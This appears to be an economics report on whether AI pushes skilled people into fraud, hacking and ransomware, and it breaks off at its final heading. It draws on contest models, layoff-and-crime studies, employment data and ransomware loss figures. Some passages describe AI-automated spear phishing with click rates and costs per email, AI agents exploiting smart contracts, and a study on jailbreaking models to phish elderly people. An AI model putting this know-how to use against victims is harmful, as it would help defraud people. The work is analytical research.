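The main model fits two companies suing each other over patents well, because both have something to lose. A ransomware gang makes nothing worth taking, so it gives up no production by taking from others. Glode and Ordoñez cover such specialists in an extension about high-frequency trading, in which some firms put all their resources into taking regardless of the technology. Their profits rise when either φy or φa rises. Higher profits would probably attract more such firms, but the model fixes their number, so it is little help in predicting how many people would join gangs.

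The model also has no fines or prison sentences, which is reasonable for lobbying but not for fraud. If courts confiscated half of everything firms take, the share of resources spent on taking would drop from 48% to 39% when φa is 0.5, and from 83% to 77% when φa is 1. Even with this punishment, better technology for taking still increases that share.

If the fine for taking is fixed in dollars, better production pushes firms toward taking, because the loot grows with productivity while the fine does not, and φy no longer cancels. Prison keeps its deterrent effect better than a fixed fine, because prisoners lose legal earnings, which rise with productivity. But if AI lowers what skilled people can earn legally, they lose less by going to prison, so the threat of it deters them less.

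The model also holds each firm's resources fixed, but AI could increase them, as extra staff would. If a firm's resources grow from 25 units to 100 and φa is 0.5, the share it spends on taking rises only from 48% to 49.5%. But the amount of effort it directs at its victims roughly quadruples, from 12 units to 49.5.

### When the same effort also defends

A company's patent lawyers can defend it against lawsuits as well as file them. The 2022 draft allows for this by making the fraction that a rival can take depend on the gap between the two firms' efforts, X − x. An extra lawyer is then useful twice over, because the firm takes more and loses less. When the two firms are alike, the condition becomes

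y′(s)·[1 − φa·a(0)] = 2·φa·y(s)·a′(0)

The 2 reflects the lawyer's double use, and a(0) appears because both firms choose the same effort, so the gap between them is zero. Each firm loses the same fraction of its output as it would if neither had hired lawyers, so all of that effort is wasted. φy cancels again, and a higher φa draws more resources out of production.

The published paper adds firms that defend themselves but never take. These firms also move resources out of production when φa rises. AI that strengthens attackers could therefore move a lot of skilled labour from production into defence without creating any new attackers.

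In both versions, a higher φa improves attack and defence together. AI might instead improve defence more than attack. Defences that need no extra work, such as software that repairs its own flaws, would do this by making taking less effective. If they lower φa from 0.5 to 0.1, the share of resources spent on taking in the main model falls from 48% to 22%.

Defence that takes effort is more complicated, because attackers respond to it. Ebel and Mitra's *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) models an attacker who at first tries harder as spending on defence rises. Beyond a certain point the attacker cuts back, and at a level that Ebel and Mitra call the price of deterrence, gives up. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe's *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (2024) finds something similar in a model of two states that choose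 how heavily to arm. The states do best when defence has a strong advantage, because a few weapons are then enough to deter an attack, and worst when the balance between offence and defence is somewhere in the middle. If companies and criminals behave in the same way, a modest improvement in defence could draw more people into the contest before a larger one allows them to leave.

*Swords or Plowshares?* (Grossman and Kim, 1995) treats spending on weapons and spending on fortifications as separate choices. It shows that one possible outcome is that nobody spends on weapons and property is completely secure. People may still have to pay for fortifications, so even a society without predation can have many skilled people in defensive work.

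How far AI helps defenders may depend on how well they share information. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, modelled a contest between an attacker and a defender who both invest in AI. The defender has to watch *N* entry points, such as email accounts and web servers. Bono compares how much an extra unit of attack raises the chance of a break-in with how much an extra unit of defence lowers it. If the defender's attention is divided equally among the entry points, this ratio starts at

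R = αN / (δs·[1 + γ(N − 1)])

Here α is the strength of the attacker's AI and δs is the strength of the defender's. γ ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how much a warning at one entry point helps at the others. The defender has the advantage when R is below 1.

Suppose the defender's AI is ten times as strong as the attacker's, and there are 50 entry points. If the defender cannot use warnings from one entry point to protect another (γ = 0), R is 5 and the attacker has the advantage despite weaker AI. R falls to 0.85 if γ is only 0.1, and to 0.1 if γ is 1, at which point the number of entry points no longer matters. R can rise again later, because attackers have more to gain from adapting to a company's defences when those defences are larger.

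Bono also argues, without deriving it formally, that companies spend too much on protecting themselves and too little on sharing warnings. Some of the spending on protection only diverts attackers to other companies. A shared warning helps everyone, but the company that provides it gets only a small part of the benefit. If that is right, some skilled people work in computer security because companies are competing to be harder targets than one another.

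All this assumes that companies invest in defence. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that an attacker who invests will have the advantage over a company that doesn't. It also draws on work by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who found that when both sides spend little, extra spending tends to help attackers. It may also be hard to improve defence without also helping attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, notes that tools for finding flaws in software can help whoever wants to exploit them.

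### When AI supplies the skill

The resources in Glode and Ordoñez's model could be either staff or computing power. Once AI does some of the work, a firm can devote more resources to taking while employing fewer people to do it.

Suppose all 25 units are people at first and φa is 0.5, so 12 people work on taking. AI then raises φa to 1, and the firm spends 20.8 units on taking. If computers supply a quarter of those units, the firm needs 15.6 people for taking, more than the original 12. If they supply three quarters, it needs only 5.2. The number of people working on taking falls whenever computers supply more than about 42% of the effort.

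*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) models the choice between a person and AI one task at a time, based on cost. The cost of using AI includes a share of its training cost, the cost of running it and a further cost that depends on the capability required. Suppose a skilled person charges $200 to build a fake investment website. A gang could spend $50,000 training its own AI, which would then build each site for $5. At a saving of $195 a site, the gang would recover the training cost after 257 sites. But if it can rent a general model that a company trained for millions of lawful customers, it avoids the $50,000 and saves money from the first site. Criminals can therefore replace skilled people even if there are too few criminals to pay for the technology themselves.

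Bono describes the same change in hacking. The supply of skill used to limit how often attackers could find flaws, write code to exploit them and move through a victim's network, but attackers can increasingly do more of each by buying more computing power.

In the main model, taking bids up the price of resources. This raises pay if the resources are people, but if they are computers, the money may go to their owners. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) adds that a fixed stock of computers earns its owners a lasting premium only if demand reaches the limit of the work the computers can do. If there is spare computing capacity, competition keeps its price low, and neither skilled people nor computer owners earn much extra from the growth in taking.

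*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models an extreme case, a future in which AI has replaced all human labour and each household controls an amount of AI labour that depends on its wealth. The total amount of AI labour is fixed, so one household can gain only at another's expense. People prepare for this contest by saving, and a talented person has no advantage over an equally rich one. The fixed total is a doubtful assumption, since companies can build more computers, but the model shows that a society can have a lot of competition over existing wealth that uses no human talent.

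Before that point, substitution can make the remaining skilled people more or less valuable. Suppose AI can write a thousand fraudulent messages but cannot talk a suspicious accountant into paying. Each reply then creates work for a skilled caller, and as replies increase, gangs have to pay good callers more. If AI learns to handle the calls too, gangs can make more calls while paying callers less.

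## Studies of job loss and crime, and what AI has done to skilled jobs

The American economist Gary Becker described the choice between legal work and crime as a comparison of costs and benefits in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). In simplified form, a person commits a crime if

*G* − *pF* > *W*

where *G* is the expected gain, *p* is the chance of punishment, *F* is what the punishment would cost that person in money terms, and *W* is what the same time would earn in legal work.

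Suppose a programmer could make $100,000 a year from fraud, with a 10% chance of a punishment she would pay $400,000 to avoid. Fraud is then worth $60,000 to her, so she keeps a job that pays $90,000. If she loses that job to AI and her next-best job pays $45,000, fraud becomes the better option, unless her dislike of stealing outweighs the $15,000 difference.

This is hard to test by comparing employed and unemployed people, because they differ in other ways. A drinking problem can lead to both a job loss and an arrest. Economists therefore use mass layoffs as quasi-experiments, because a firm that dismisses a third of its staff usually does so because of its own troubles, not each worker's conduct.

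### How much crime rises after a layoff

The largest of these studies, *The Effect of Job Loss and Unemployment Insurance on Crime in Brazil* (Britto, Pinotti and Sampaio, 2022), linked men's employment records to criminal court cases from 2009 to 2017. It matched each of about 1.2 million men who had lost their jobs in mass layoffs with a man of the same age, pay level, job tenure, industry and state who had kept his. Over the next four years, dismissal raised the yearly chance of prosecution by 0.12 percentage points, or 23%, from a base of 0.52%.

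Employers can still choose whom to dismiss in a mass layoff, and the dismissed men had been prosecuted more often than their matches even before the layoff. In their online supplement, Britto and colleagues address this by looking at firms that dismissed at least 90% of their staff and so had little room to choose. At these firms, the earlier gap almost disappears, but dismissal still raises prosecutions by about 20%.

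*Job Displacement and Crime* (Bennett and Ouazad, 2016) followed 102,376 men in Denmark, born between 1945 and 1960, who had all worked full-time for the same employer for at least three years by 1989. Some lost their jobs between 1990 and 1994, when their firms shrank by 30% or more. In the year of dismissal, their chance of committing an offence that led to a conviction rose from 1.33% to 1.85%. In the years before, they had been no more likely to commit crimes than other long-serving workers.

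*Job Loss, Credit, and Crime in Colombia* (Khanna, Medina and colleagues, 2021) studied 457,096 workers in Medellín, a city with powerful street gangs. It compared workers at firms that had dismissed between 30% and 90% of their staff in 2010 with workers at other firms, and counted only first arrests. The arrest rate was 0.16% in the year before the layoffs. It rose by 47% in the year of the layoffs and was still 35% above that 0.16% rate a year later.

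The last column of the table converts these results into extra people caught per year for every 100,000 dismissed.

| | Workers | Measure of crime | Yearly rate before | Increase | Extra people per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | men aged 20–50 | prosecution | 0.52% | 23% | 120 |
| Denmark | men over 30 with long tenure | offence leading to conviction | 1.33% | 39% | 520 |
| Medellín | men and women aged 20–60 | first arrest | 0.16% | 47% | 75 |

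The rows are not strictly comparable, partly because the Danish figures include drink-driving. But in all three places, layoffs brought fewer than 1% of dismissed workers into the crime figures. Rege, Skardhamar and colleagues (*Job Displacement and Crime*) found an effect of similar size in Norway, where criminal charges against young men rose by 20% in the year they lost their jobs.

### Which crimes, and which workers

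Most of the additional crimes needed little technical skill. In Brazil, prosecutions for economically motivated crimes rose by 43%. Robbery rose by 91%, and homicide by 32%. Fraud makes up only 3.7% of all Brazilian prosecutions. In Denmark, the increase was mainly in property crime. Among dismissed workers, about 10% of property crimes were fraud and 62% were theft. In Medellín, job loss affected property crime more than violent crime.

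The effect was strongest among young workers. In Brazil, men under about 30 and men who had held their jobs only briefly account for most of it. In Medellín, it was largest for men and for workers aged 20 to 25, the group that gangs try hardest to recruit.

The evidence on education is mixed. Among Danish men with no more than a high-school education, the chance of committing a property crime rose by 0.97 percentage points in the year of dismissal, more than twice the average increase. Men with vocational training lost their jobs most often, but Bennett and Ouazad found no significant increase in crime among them. Unemployment among people with such training was generally low, so many probably found new work quickly. In a later summary of the research, Bennett and Ouazad reported no increase at all among university graduates.

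Britto and colleagues, by contrast, found that education made no difference to the effect in Brazil. But they measured the effect as a percentage of each man's expected crime rate. If graduates rarely commit crimes, the same percentage increase produces few extra offences. The sample also included few highly educated men. The men dismissed in mass layoffs averaged 10.1 years of schooling, and only 3% were managers.

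The Danish graduates are the closest match to the people AI might displace, and their result is reassuring. But they were men in their thirties and forties with long careers behind them, they lived in a country with generous unemployment benefits, and they lost their jobs before most people had used the internet. A 24-year-old programmer who loses a job today has fewer savings and can commit fraud from home against victims in another country.

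Official records also miss offenders whom the police never identify. This matters less for comparing burglary by dismissed and employed workers if the police are equally likely to catch both. But it is a serious problem for studying a move from burglary to hacking, because if dismissed workers took up a crime that police rarely solve, the records would understate the increase.

### The role of ready cash

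Becker's formula suggests that people turn to crime after a layoff because legal work now pays them less. They may also do so because they run out of money. Brazil's unemployment benefits help separate the two explanations.

Dismissed workers in Brazil could claim unemployment benefits for up to five months, but only if at least 16 months had passed since the layoff that led to their previous claim. Britto and colleagues compared men dismissed just after the 16 months had passed with men dismissed just before. The two groups were otherwise alike, but the men who qualified were 21% less likely to be prosecuted in the six months after dismissal. After an adjustment for men who qualified but did not claim, the benefits fully offset the effect of job loss on prosecution.

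The estimate is imprecise. If benefits had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance about 8% of the time. But the timing supports an effect, because the difference disappeared when benefits ended. In a separate comparison with employed men, arrests of offenders caught in the act also rose by 36% as soon as the payments stopped.

Becker's comparison does not explain this well. The benefits gave a man money for rent and food, but they did not make legal work more attractive than crime, because he lost them if he found a formal job and kept them if the police arrested him. Britto and colleagues conclude that lack of cash was the main reason for the increase in crime. They think stress also contributed, because offences that bring in no money, such as disobeying the police, became more common too.

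Results from Medellín are consistent with this. After a financial reform in 2009, several shops and finance companies became banks and opened 19 branches in the city. Khanna and colleagues used the distance from each worker's home to the nearest new branch to predict how much that worker could borrow. Layoffs led to fewer arrests over the next two years among workers with better access to credit than among those with worse access.

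The Danish evidence is less clear. The published version of *Job Displacement, Unemployment, and Crime* reports that crime spiked when benefits ended, but that benefits did not significantly offset the effect of lost earnings.

If cash is what matters most, a senior engineer with savings and severance pay is unlikely to turn to crime soon after a layoff, even if the engineer's legal pay has fallen as much as a labourer's. A graduate with debts who has never found a first job would be more likely to. In the Brazilian results, the increase in first offences was largest in the first year after dismissal, while the effect on repeat offending grew over time. Some of the men seem to have started criminal careers, the case in which Acemoglu's model predicts lasting damage.

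### Job loss and cybercrime

There seems to be no quasi-experiment on whether dismissed programmers turn to cybercrime. The closest study uses Dutch police and employment records from 2000 to 2012. Weulen Kranenbarg (2018) compared each person's years with a job to their years without one, for 870 adults whom the police had suspected of cybercrime and more than a million suspected of traditional crimes.

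People were less likely to commit traditional crimes while they had a job. Employment had no statistically significant relationship with cybercrime, and the estimates leaned towards more offending during employment. Weulen Kranenbarg suggests work can provide opportunities for cybercrime. A network administrator, for example, has passwords and knows where a company keeps its valuable data, and loses much of that access after leaving the job. With only 870 suspects, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. It also compares all periods in and out of work, including those people chose.

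*Demographic and socioeconomic characteristics of cybercrime offenders in Sweden* (Rostami, Padyab and colleagues, 2026) used national registers from 2000 to 2022 and found that most known offenders had low incomes and little education, unlike the people Baumol worried about. But its definition of cybercrime includes online threats and crimes against children, which take little technical skill. The police may also catch careless offenders more often than skilled ones.

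*The effect of state characteristics and cybercrime* (Liu, 2020), a student thesis, offers weaker evidence still. It found that unemployment in American states predicted the number of complaints about online crime but not the amount of money lost. Complaints are a poor guide to where offenders live, since a victim in Ohio may have lost money to someone in Lagos. Unemployed people may also be easier targets for fake job offers.

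Researchers at Binghamton University have proposed that layoffs expose companies to data breaches, because angry employees may take risks or seek revenge while they still have access. Such breaches would be a real harm, but someone who leaks a former employer's files once has not changed occupation. Kaspersky's *Dark web attracts laid-off workers, teenagers, and elite talent* (2025) attributes some of the résumés on criminal forums to layoffs, but it has no comparison group to show how many would have appeared without layoffs.

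### Places with more skill than jobs

The idea that unemployed programmers become cybercriminals draws heavily on the example of Eastern Europe. Jonathan Lusthaus (2018), a sociologist at Oxford, interviewed more than 200 people for *Industry of Anonymity*, including investigators, security specialists and former cybercriminals. Many of them gave a similar explanation for the region's large number of capable hackers. Schools and universities there had a strong tradition of teaching mathematics and computing, but after communism collapsed there were too few well-paid jobs for the people they trained. Some of those people used their skills illegally, whereas someone equally able in California could join or start a technology company.

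This is the best evidence that skilled people in particular turn to predation when legal work is scarce. But it comes from interviews, and the region differed from California in other ways. Lusthaus also describes corrupt officials who protected cybercriminals, and police who had little interest in crimes against foreigners. In Becker's terms, both *W* and *p* were low, and the interviews can't show how much each contributed.

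A programmer who turns to crime after losing a job in Denmark or the United States faces a real risk of prison. If AI lets Western companies do without contract programmers in countries where the police ignore fraud against foreigners, those programmers' situation will be much closer to that of Lusthaus's hackers. The economic studies of dismissed workers do not cover anyone like them.

### What AI has done to skilled jobs

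AI could push skilled people into crime through layoffs only if it eliminates their jobs. The best-known evidence on whether it has done so comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), in which Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records on millions of workers from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI can do, and followed employment in each age group after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

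By July 2025, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% from its peak. Across the occupations most exposed to AI, employment in this age group fell by 13% relative to the least exposed ones, according to the first version of the paper. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall. Pay changed little, and the job losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. The losses were hard to find where people use it to help them do the tasks themselves.

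The pattern may have causes other than AI. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, and a change in American tax law made software development more expensive that same year. The pattern remained when Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared exposed and unexposed workers within the same firm, and when they left out technology firms. But a company that expects hard times may stop hiring junior programmers before junior salespeople, and a comparison within the firm would not distinguish that from an effect of AI.

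Studies of the wider labour market found much smaller effects. In a study for the Budget Lab at Yale, Martha Gimbel, Molly Kinder and colleagues (2025) found that the mix of occupations in the United States was changing only slightly faster than when earlier technologies such as the internet arrived, and that the change had begun before ChatGPT. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025), linked surveys of 25,000 workers in Denmark, in 11 occupations exposed to AI, to official records and found almost no effect on earnings or hours.

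These findings can all be true. Young developers are such a small part of the workforce that a 20% fall in their number would barely change the national mix of jobs. The Danish records end in 2024 and mostly cover people who already had jobs. All the figures predate a large improvement in AI's ability to program on its own, so they probably understate its effect on programmers today.

The fall in young people's employment resembles the case in Ide and Talamàs's model where AI works alone at the level of a junior worker. It also makes the research on crime harder to apply, because that research follows people who lost a job, while much of AI's effect seems to fall on people whom companies never hired. They get no severance pay, and often no unemployment benefits. They are also in the age group that reacted most strongly in Brazil and Medellín. But many have degrees, and families who can support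 them for a while.

How easily dismissed workers can find other work may matter just as much. Khanna and colleagues found that arrests rose by 70% among workers dismissed from shrinking sectors, with no clear increase among those dismissed from growing ones. The difference was not statistically significant. If it is real, AI is more dangerous when it reduces hiring across a whole profession than when one software company fails and its staff can move to another.

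### A back-of-envelope estimate

The following estimate is only meant to show which unknown matters most. It assumes that either 200,000 or a million skilled people in a large rich country have lost their jobs to AI, and multiplies each number by several possible rates of turning to crime.

| Assumed share who turn to crime | Where the rate comes from | If 200,000 lose their jobs | If a million lose their jobs |
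|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Danish graduates | 0 | 0 |
| 0.036% | Danish workers, fraud only | 73 | 365 |
| 0.12% | Brazilian men, any crime | 240 | 1,200 |
| 0.52% | Danish workers, any crime | 1,040 | 5,200 |
| 0.73% | Danish workers, fraud only, if police catch one in 20 | 1,460 | 7,300 |
| 5% | a pessimistic guess | 10,000 | 50,000 |

The fraud rate of 0.036% is the Danish increase in property crime, 0.38 percentage points, multiplied by 9.6%, which is fraud's share of all property crime by dismissed workers. This assumes that fraud made up the same share of the increase.

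The number of layoffs is uncertain, because a company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or may leave posts empty without announcing it. But a fivefold error in that number changes the answer only fivefold, while the rates above zero differ by a factor of more than 100. None of those rates comes from a study of dismissed programmers.

Much of that uncertainty comes from not knowing what share of offenders the police catch, and better employment statistics would not reduce this part of it. With 200,000 layoffs and the Danish fraud rate, the estimate is 365 people if the police catch one in five offenders, and 7,300 if they catch one in a hundred.

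Even with an accurate count of the people who turn to crime, the damage would depend on what they do. Seventy people who each send false invoices are a minor problem for a large country, but the same number writing ransomware and renting it to others could supply thousands of attacks. AI may also do the work of skilled criminals, leaving fewer openings for them.

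## Tests and loss records: what AI does to the payoff from fraud and hacking

Layoffs change one side of Becker's formula, the value of legal work. AI can also change the other side, the expected gain from crime. An attack pays when

success rate × take > cost

The take is what a successful attempt brings in, and the cost is what each attempt uses up, including the attacker's time.

Suppose a swindler writes to people who could each lose $10,000, and one in a thousand falls for the scam. Each message brings in $10 on average. If researching the victim and writing a tailored message costs $30 in skilled labour, the swindler loses $20 per message. If AI does the same work for 10 cents, the swindler makes $9.90 per message.

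Cheaper messages also make it profitable to target people who were not worth a skilled person's time. At this success rate, a $30 message written by hand is profitable only if the target could lose more than $30,000, as a company's finance department could. A 10-cent message written with AI is profitable against anyone who could lose more than $100. Writing to everyone in a town of 10,000 people would cost a swindler $300,000 by hand and $1,000 with AI. If each person could lose $1,000, the swindler would expect ten victims and $10,000.

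Scammers have to deal with replies as well as write the first message. Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research argued in *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?* (2012) that an implausible story saves scammers labour, since sceptical people don't answer it. If AI can handle the replies too, scammers can tell more plausible stories even though more sceptics will answer.

### Tests of AI-written phishing

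Phishing messages trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues recruited 101 people around universities, told them to expect marketing emails, and divided them at random into four groups. In the control group, which received ordinary spam, 12% clicked the link. Human experts wrote to the second group, and 54% clicked. For the third group, AI researched each person online and wrote the email without human help, and again 54% clicked. For the fourth group, a person checked and corrected the AI's work, and 56% clicked.

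With only about 25 people in each group, the test could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points between AI and the experts. The comparison was also uneven because the experts wrote one email for their whole group, offering research jobs to students, while AI wrote a separate email for each person.

A high click rate doesn't require AI either. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) describes an experiment from 2017 in which Goel, Williams and Dincelli sent imitation phishing emails to 7,225 students. On average 13.3% clicked, but an email about a threat to their course registration got 37.3%. AI makes a larger difference to cost. Heiding and colleagues took about 34 minutes per person to do the AI's research and writing by hand for four people, while the AI did it for about four cents.

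Later studies provide less evidence on success rates. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025) sent AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California and deceived some of them, but did not compare these emails with human-written ones. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), people rated AI emails based on public social media posts as less suspicious than phishing emails from the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body. Personal detail seemed to reduce suspicion, since seven of the ten AI emails rated most suspicious were weakly personalised, compared with two of the ten rated least suspicious. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) varied the amount of workplace detail in AI emails and asked people whether they would open the link. People who know they are judging emails are probably more careful than people hurrying through an inbox, so neither 2026 study provides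 a success rate for the break-even rule.

### What a click is worth

Heiding and colleagues also estimated whether their emails would be profitable. They assumed that a successful fraud brings in $136 and that 2.35% of clicks lead to one. They took the second figure from ordinary online marketing because they found no credible estimate for fraud. On these assumptions, an expert's email brings in about $1.73 and takes half an hour. An AI email brings in about the same but takes one minute of a person's time, plus five cents in other costs.

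The table shows the profit per hour after subtracting what the same hour would earn in an average legal job.

| | Share who clicked | Profit per hour at US wages | Profit per hour at Russian wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spam | 12% | −$33.10 | −$4.00 |
| Human experts | 54% | −$31.10 | −$2.00 |
| AI alone | 54% | $65.70 | $94.80 |
| AI with human checks | 56% | $7.40 | $36.50 |

If only 0.6% of clicks lead to a successful fraud, AI phishing loses money at US wages but still earns $17.90 an hour at Russian wages. All these profit estimates are probably too high, because they leave out the time needed to turn a click into money. Heiding and colleagues add that large profits may not last once people adapt. Building the tool would cost about $16,120 in a programmer's time, which a fraudster at Russian wages would recover after about 10,000 targets.

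Human checking raised the click rate by two percentage points. That increase is worth about 6 cents an email on a $136 fraud, enough to pay for seven seconds of work at the average US wage. On a $1 million fraud it would be worth $470 an email, or more than 13 hours of work. A two-point difference could easily be chance, so the exact figures mean little. But if the target is rich enough, it is worth paying a skilled person for even a small improvement, which is rarely worthwhile for poorer targets.

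### A test in dollars

Xiao, Killian and colleagues tested AI agents on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and trade cryptocurrency automatically. A flaw in a contract can let an attacker take the money directly, so the researchers didn't have to guess what a click is worth. In a project with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, they ran the agents against copies of real contracts in a simulation and added up the money the agents could have taken.

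The first test used smart contracts that real attackers had already robbed. From those robbed after the models' training data ended, three models could together have taken $4.6 million. Over the previous year, the amount that leading models could take had doubled about every 1.3 months. But two contracts accounted for 92% of the $4.6 million. Because every contract in the test had a flaw that someone had already exploited, the results exclude the cost of searching through sound ones.

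A second test, in October 2025, included that cost. Two models searched 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws, and both found two new flaws, worth $3,694 together. The search cost $3,476 with the cheaper model. For the break-even rule, the success rate was 0.07% and the average take was $1,847, so each contract brought in $1.30 on average and cost $1.22 to check. A person on the average US wage would have had to check each contract in just over two minutes to match that cost.

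The margin has probably widened since then. Xiao and colleagues estimated that the same computing budget already produced 3.4 times as many successful attacks as it had six months earlier, and today's models are much more capable than the ones they tested, although contract developers can use the better models too.

Even the $218 profit depended on exploiting the flaws before anyone else did. Four days after an agent found one of them, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000. An anonymous volunteer rescued the money exposed by the other flaw. If two attackers had each spent $3,476 on the full search and split the proceeds, each would have received only $1,847.

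### What victims report losing

Victims reported $20.9 billion in losses to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, 26% more than in 2024, according to the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Investment fraud accounted for $8.6 billion. Complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $893 million, or 4% of the total.

The true share could be much higher, because victims often can't tell whether AI wrote a message or cloned a voice. It could also be lower, since a victim may wrongly suspect AI, and a swindler who used AI might have succeeded without it. The FBI did not record AI as a category in 2023 or 2024, so its figures can't show a trend. Total losses can also rise because more victims report them, or because more people hold cryptocurrency, which featured in over half of the 2025 losses.

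Cryptocurrency investment fraud alone cost victims $7.2 billion. The FBI attributes it largely to organised groups in Southeast Asia that use trafficked people as forced labour. Those people were forced into fraud rather than attracted by better pay than a legal job offered.

Victims' losses are a poor measure of criminals' income. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, found $820 million going in 2025 to ransomware gangs, which lock or steal victims' data and demand money. Its report *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026) puts the damage from a single attack that year, which halted production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, at about $2.5 billion, three times as much. Ransomware losses reported to the FBI add up to only $32 million. The FBI calls that figure artificially low, partly because some victims report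 no amount and it normally leaves out lost business.

### More attacks, less money from each

The $820 million in ransoms was 8% less than in 2024, although gangs claimed 50% more victims. Chainalysis expects its figure to reach $900 million or more as it identifies more payments. Even at $900 million, takings per claimed victim would have fallen by about a third. But the number of claims is unreliable because some gangs repost old victims or copy other gangs' claims.

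Ransomware attacks continued to increase in 2026. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* that the security company Check Point counted a record 2,830 victims in the third quarter, with more gangs active and fewer victims paying. The ten largest gangs accounted for less than half of the activity, according to Davison (2026) in *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3*.

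Hinton (2026), in *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*, gives figures from GuidePoint, a company that negotiates with ransomware gangs for victims. In a year, the share of its clients who paid fell from 50% to just under 21%, while the average payment rose from $240,000 to $321,000. The average per case, counting clients who paid nothing, therefore fell from $120,000 to about $66,000. But GuidePoint had only 29 cases in the later quarter, so the later average payment is based on about six clients.

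Other sources give quite different figures, partly because they cover different victims. The security company Sophos (2026) reports on organisations that suffered an attack, while Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) covers victims that Coveware helped.

| | Victims covered | Share who paid | Typical payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis | all it could trace, 2025 | 28% | $59,556 (median) |
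| Sophos | organisations whose data gangs encrypted | 48% | $769,000 (median) |
| Coveware | its own cases, third quarter of 2026 | just over 20% | $400,000 (median) |
| GuidePoint | its own cases, third quarter of 2026 | just under 21% | $321,000 (average) |

These shares are all higher than the success rate in the break-even rule, because they leave out attempts that never got into a victim's network.

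### The Binance theft

One large theft can outweigh thousands of others in loss records. The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026) reports that hackers took $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, on 29 October 2026. That is nearly eight times all the ransoms that Chainalysis traced in 2025. A graph of cryptocurrency thefts would show a boom in 2026 even if every other kind of theft had declined. The attackers also gained much less than Binance lost, because responders froze about $2.85 billion, leaving them at most $3.45 billion.

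The attackers used one of Binance's own AI tools at one stage, but the operation also took months of human work. They invented a company whose supposed chief executive interviewed a Binance engineer by video. Binance says it stopped 57 other suspected North Korean threats in 2026. If each was a comparable attempt, one success in 58 that took $3.45 billion would justify spending nearly $60 million on each attempt. This exaggerates the usual payoff, because it is based on what may be the largest financial theft ever. But it shows why skilled labour can be worth paying for when the target is rich, even though AI can write to ordinary victims for cents.

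The FBI blames the theft on a North Korean group, but North Korea denies this. If the FBI is right, the theft is weak evidence about how people choose careers, because hackers who work for a state may have had no choice.

### Easy entry and low average earnings

Herley and Dinei Florêncio argued in *A Profitless Endeavor* (2008) that phishing probably pays most phishers badly. They compared it to fishing in waters open to everyone, where boats keep arriving until the average fisherman earns about what he could earn in other work.

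Suppose one kind of fraud brings in $10 million a year however many people attempt it, and each of them could earn $50,000 legally. Ignoring the risk of prison and any moral objections, people join until 200 swindlers are earning $50,000 each. If AI helps them reach new victims and doubles the total to $20 million, the number of swindlers eventually rises to 400, each still earning $50,000. If AI instead lowers legal pay to $40,000, the number rises to 250, each earning $40,000. In both cases more people commit fraud, but none earns more than before, so low pay in fraud doesn't show that few people do it.

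Cheap AI should strengthen this argument, because Herley and Florêncio's reasoning depends on entry being easy. Prices for access to hacked networks are consistent with it. Darkweb IQ, a cybercrime prevention company quoted by Chainalysis, says the average price fell from about $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026, and attributes the fall to automation, AI-assisted tools and a glut of stolen login data. The ransomware figures are also consistent, since more gangs are making less from each attack. But Chainalysis also credits better incident response and police action, and its figures can't separate their effects from that of competition.

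The argument is weaker for the most skilled people because it concerns average earnings, while their choices depend more on the return to ability. Darkweb IQ says access with high-level control of a company's network still sells at a premium. Beginners with AI can drive down the earnings from simple phishing without competing to obtain such access. The return to ability in crime could then rise while average earnings fall, at least until AI can do the difficult work too.

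### How defenders change the payoff

Defenders can lower attackers' success rate with AI of their own. Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge 381 emails, and it flagged 97% of the 363 phishing emails and none of the 18 legitimate ones. With so few legitimate emails, the test can't rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 15%, which would make a filter unusable. The model caught all the phishing emails written by human experts but only 81% of everyday phishing.

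In the example at the start of this section, a filter that stops 97% of messages cuts the expected gain per message from $10 to 30 cents. A message that costs 10 cents is still profitable, and would be until the filter stopped 99% of them. If the victims are richer and could each lose $100,000, a handwritten message that costs $30 earns $70 without the filter and loses $27 with it, while an AI message is profitable either way. A good filter may therefore put skilled writers of phishing emails out of work before it stops phishing.

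Other defences reduce what ransomware gangs collect. Sophos found that victims restored their data from backups in 66% of cases where gangs had encrypted it, up 12 percentage points from the year before. Some gangs now threaten to publish stolen data instead of encrypting it. According to Coveware, this saves the gangs labour but gives victims less reason to pay, because they can't check that a gang has deleted its copy. Leaked chat logs from one such gang, the Silent Ransom Group, have since revealed the names of several victims who had paid for secrecy.

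### Who keeps the gain

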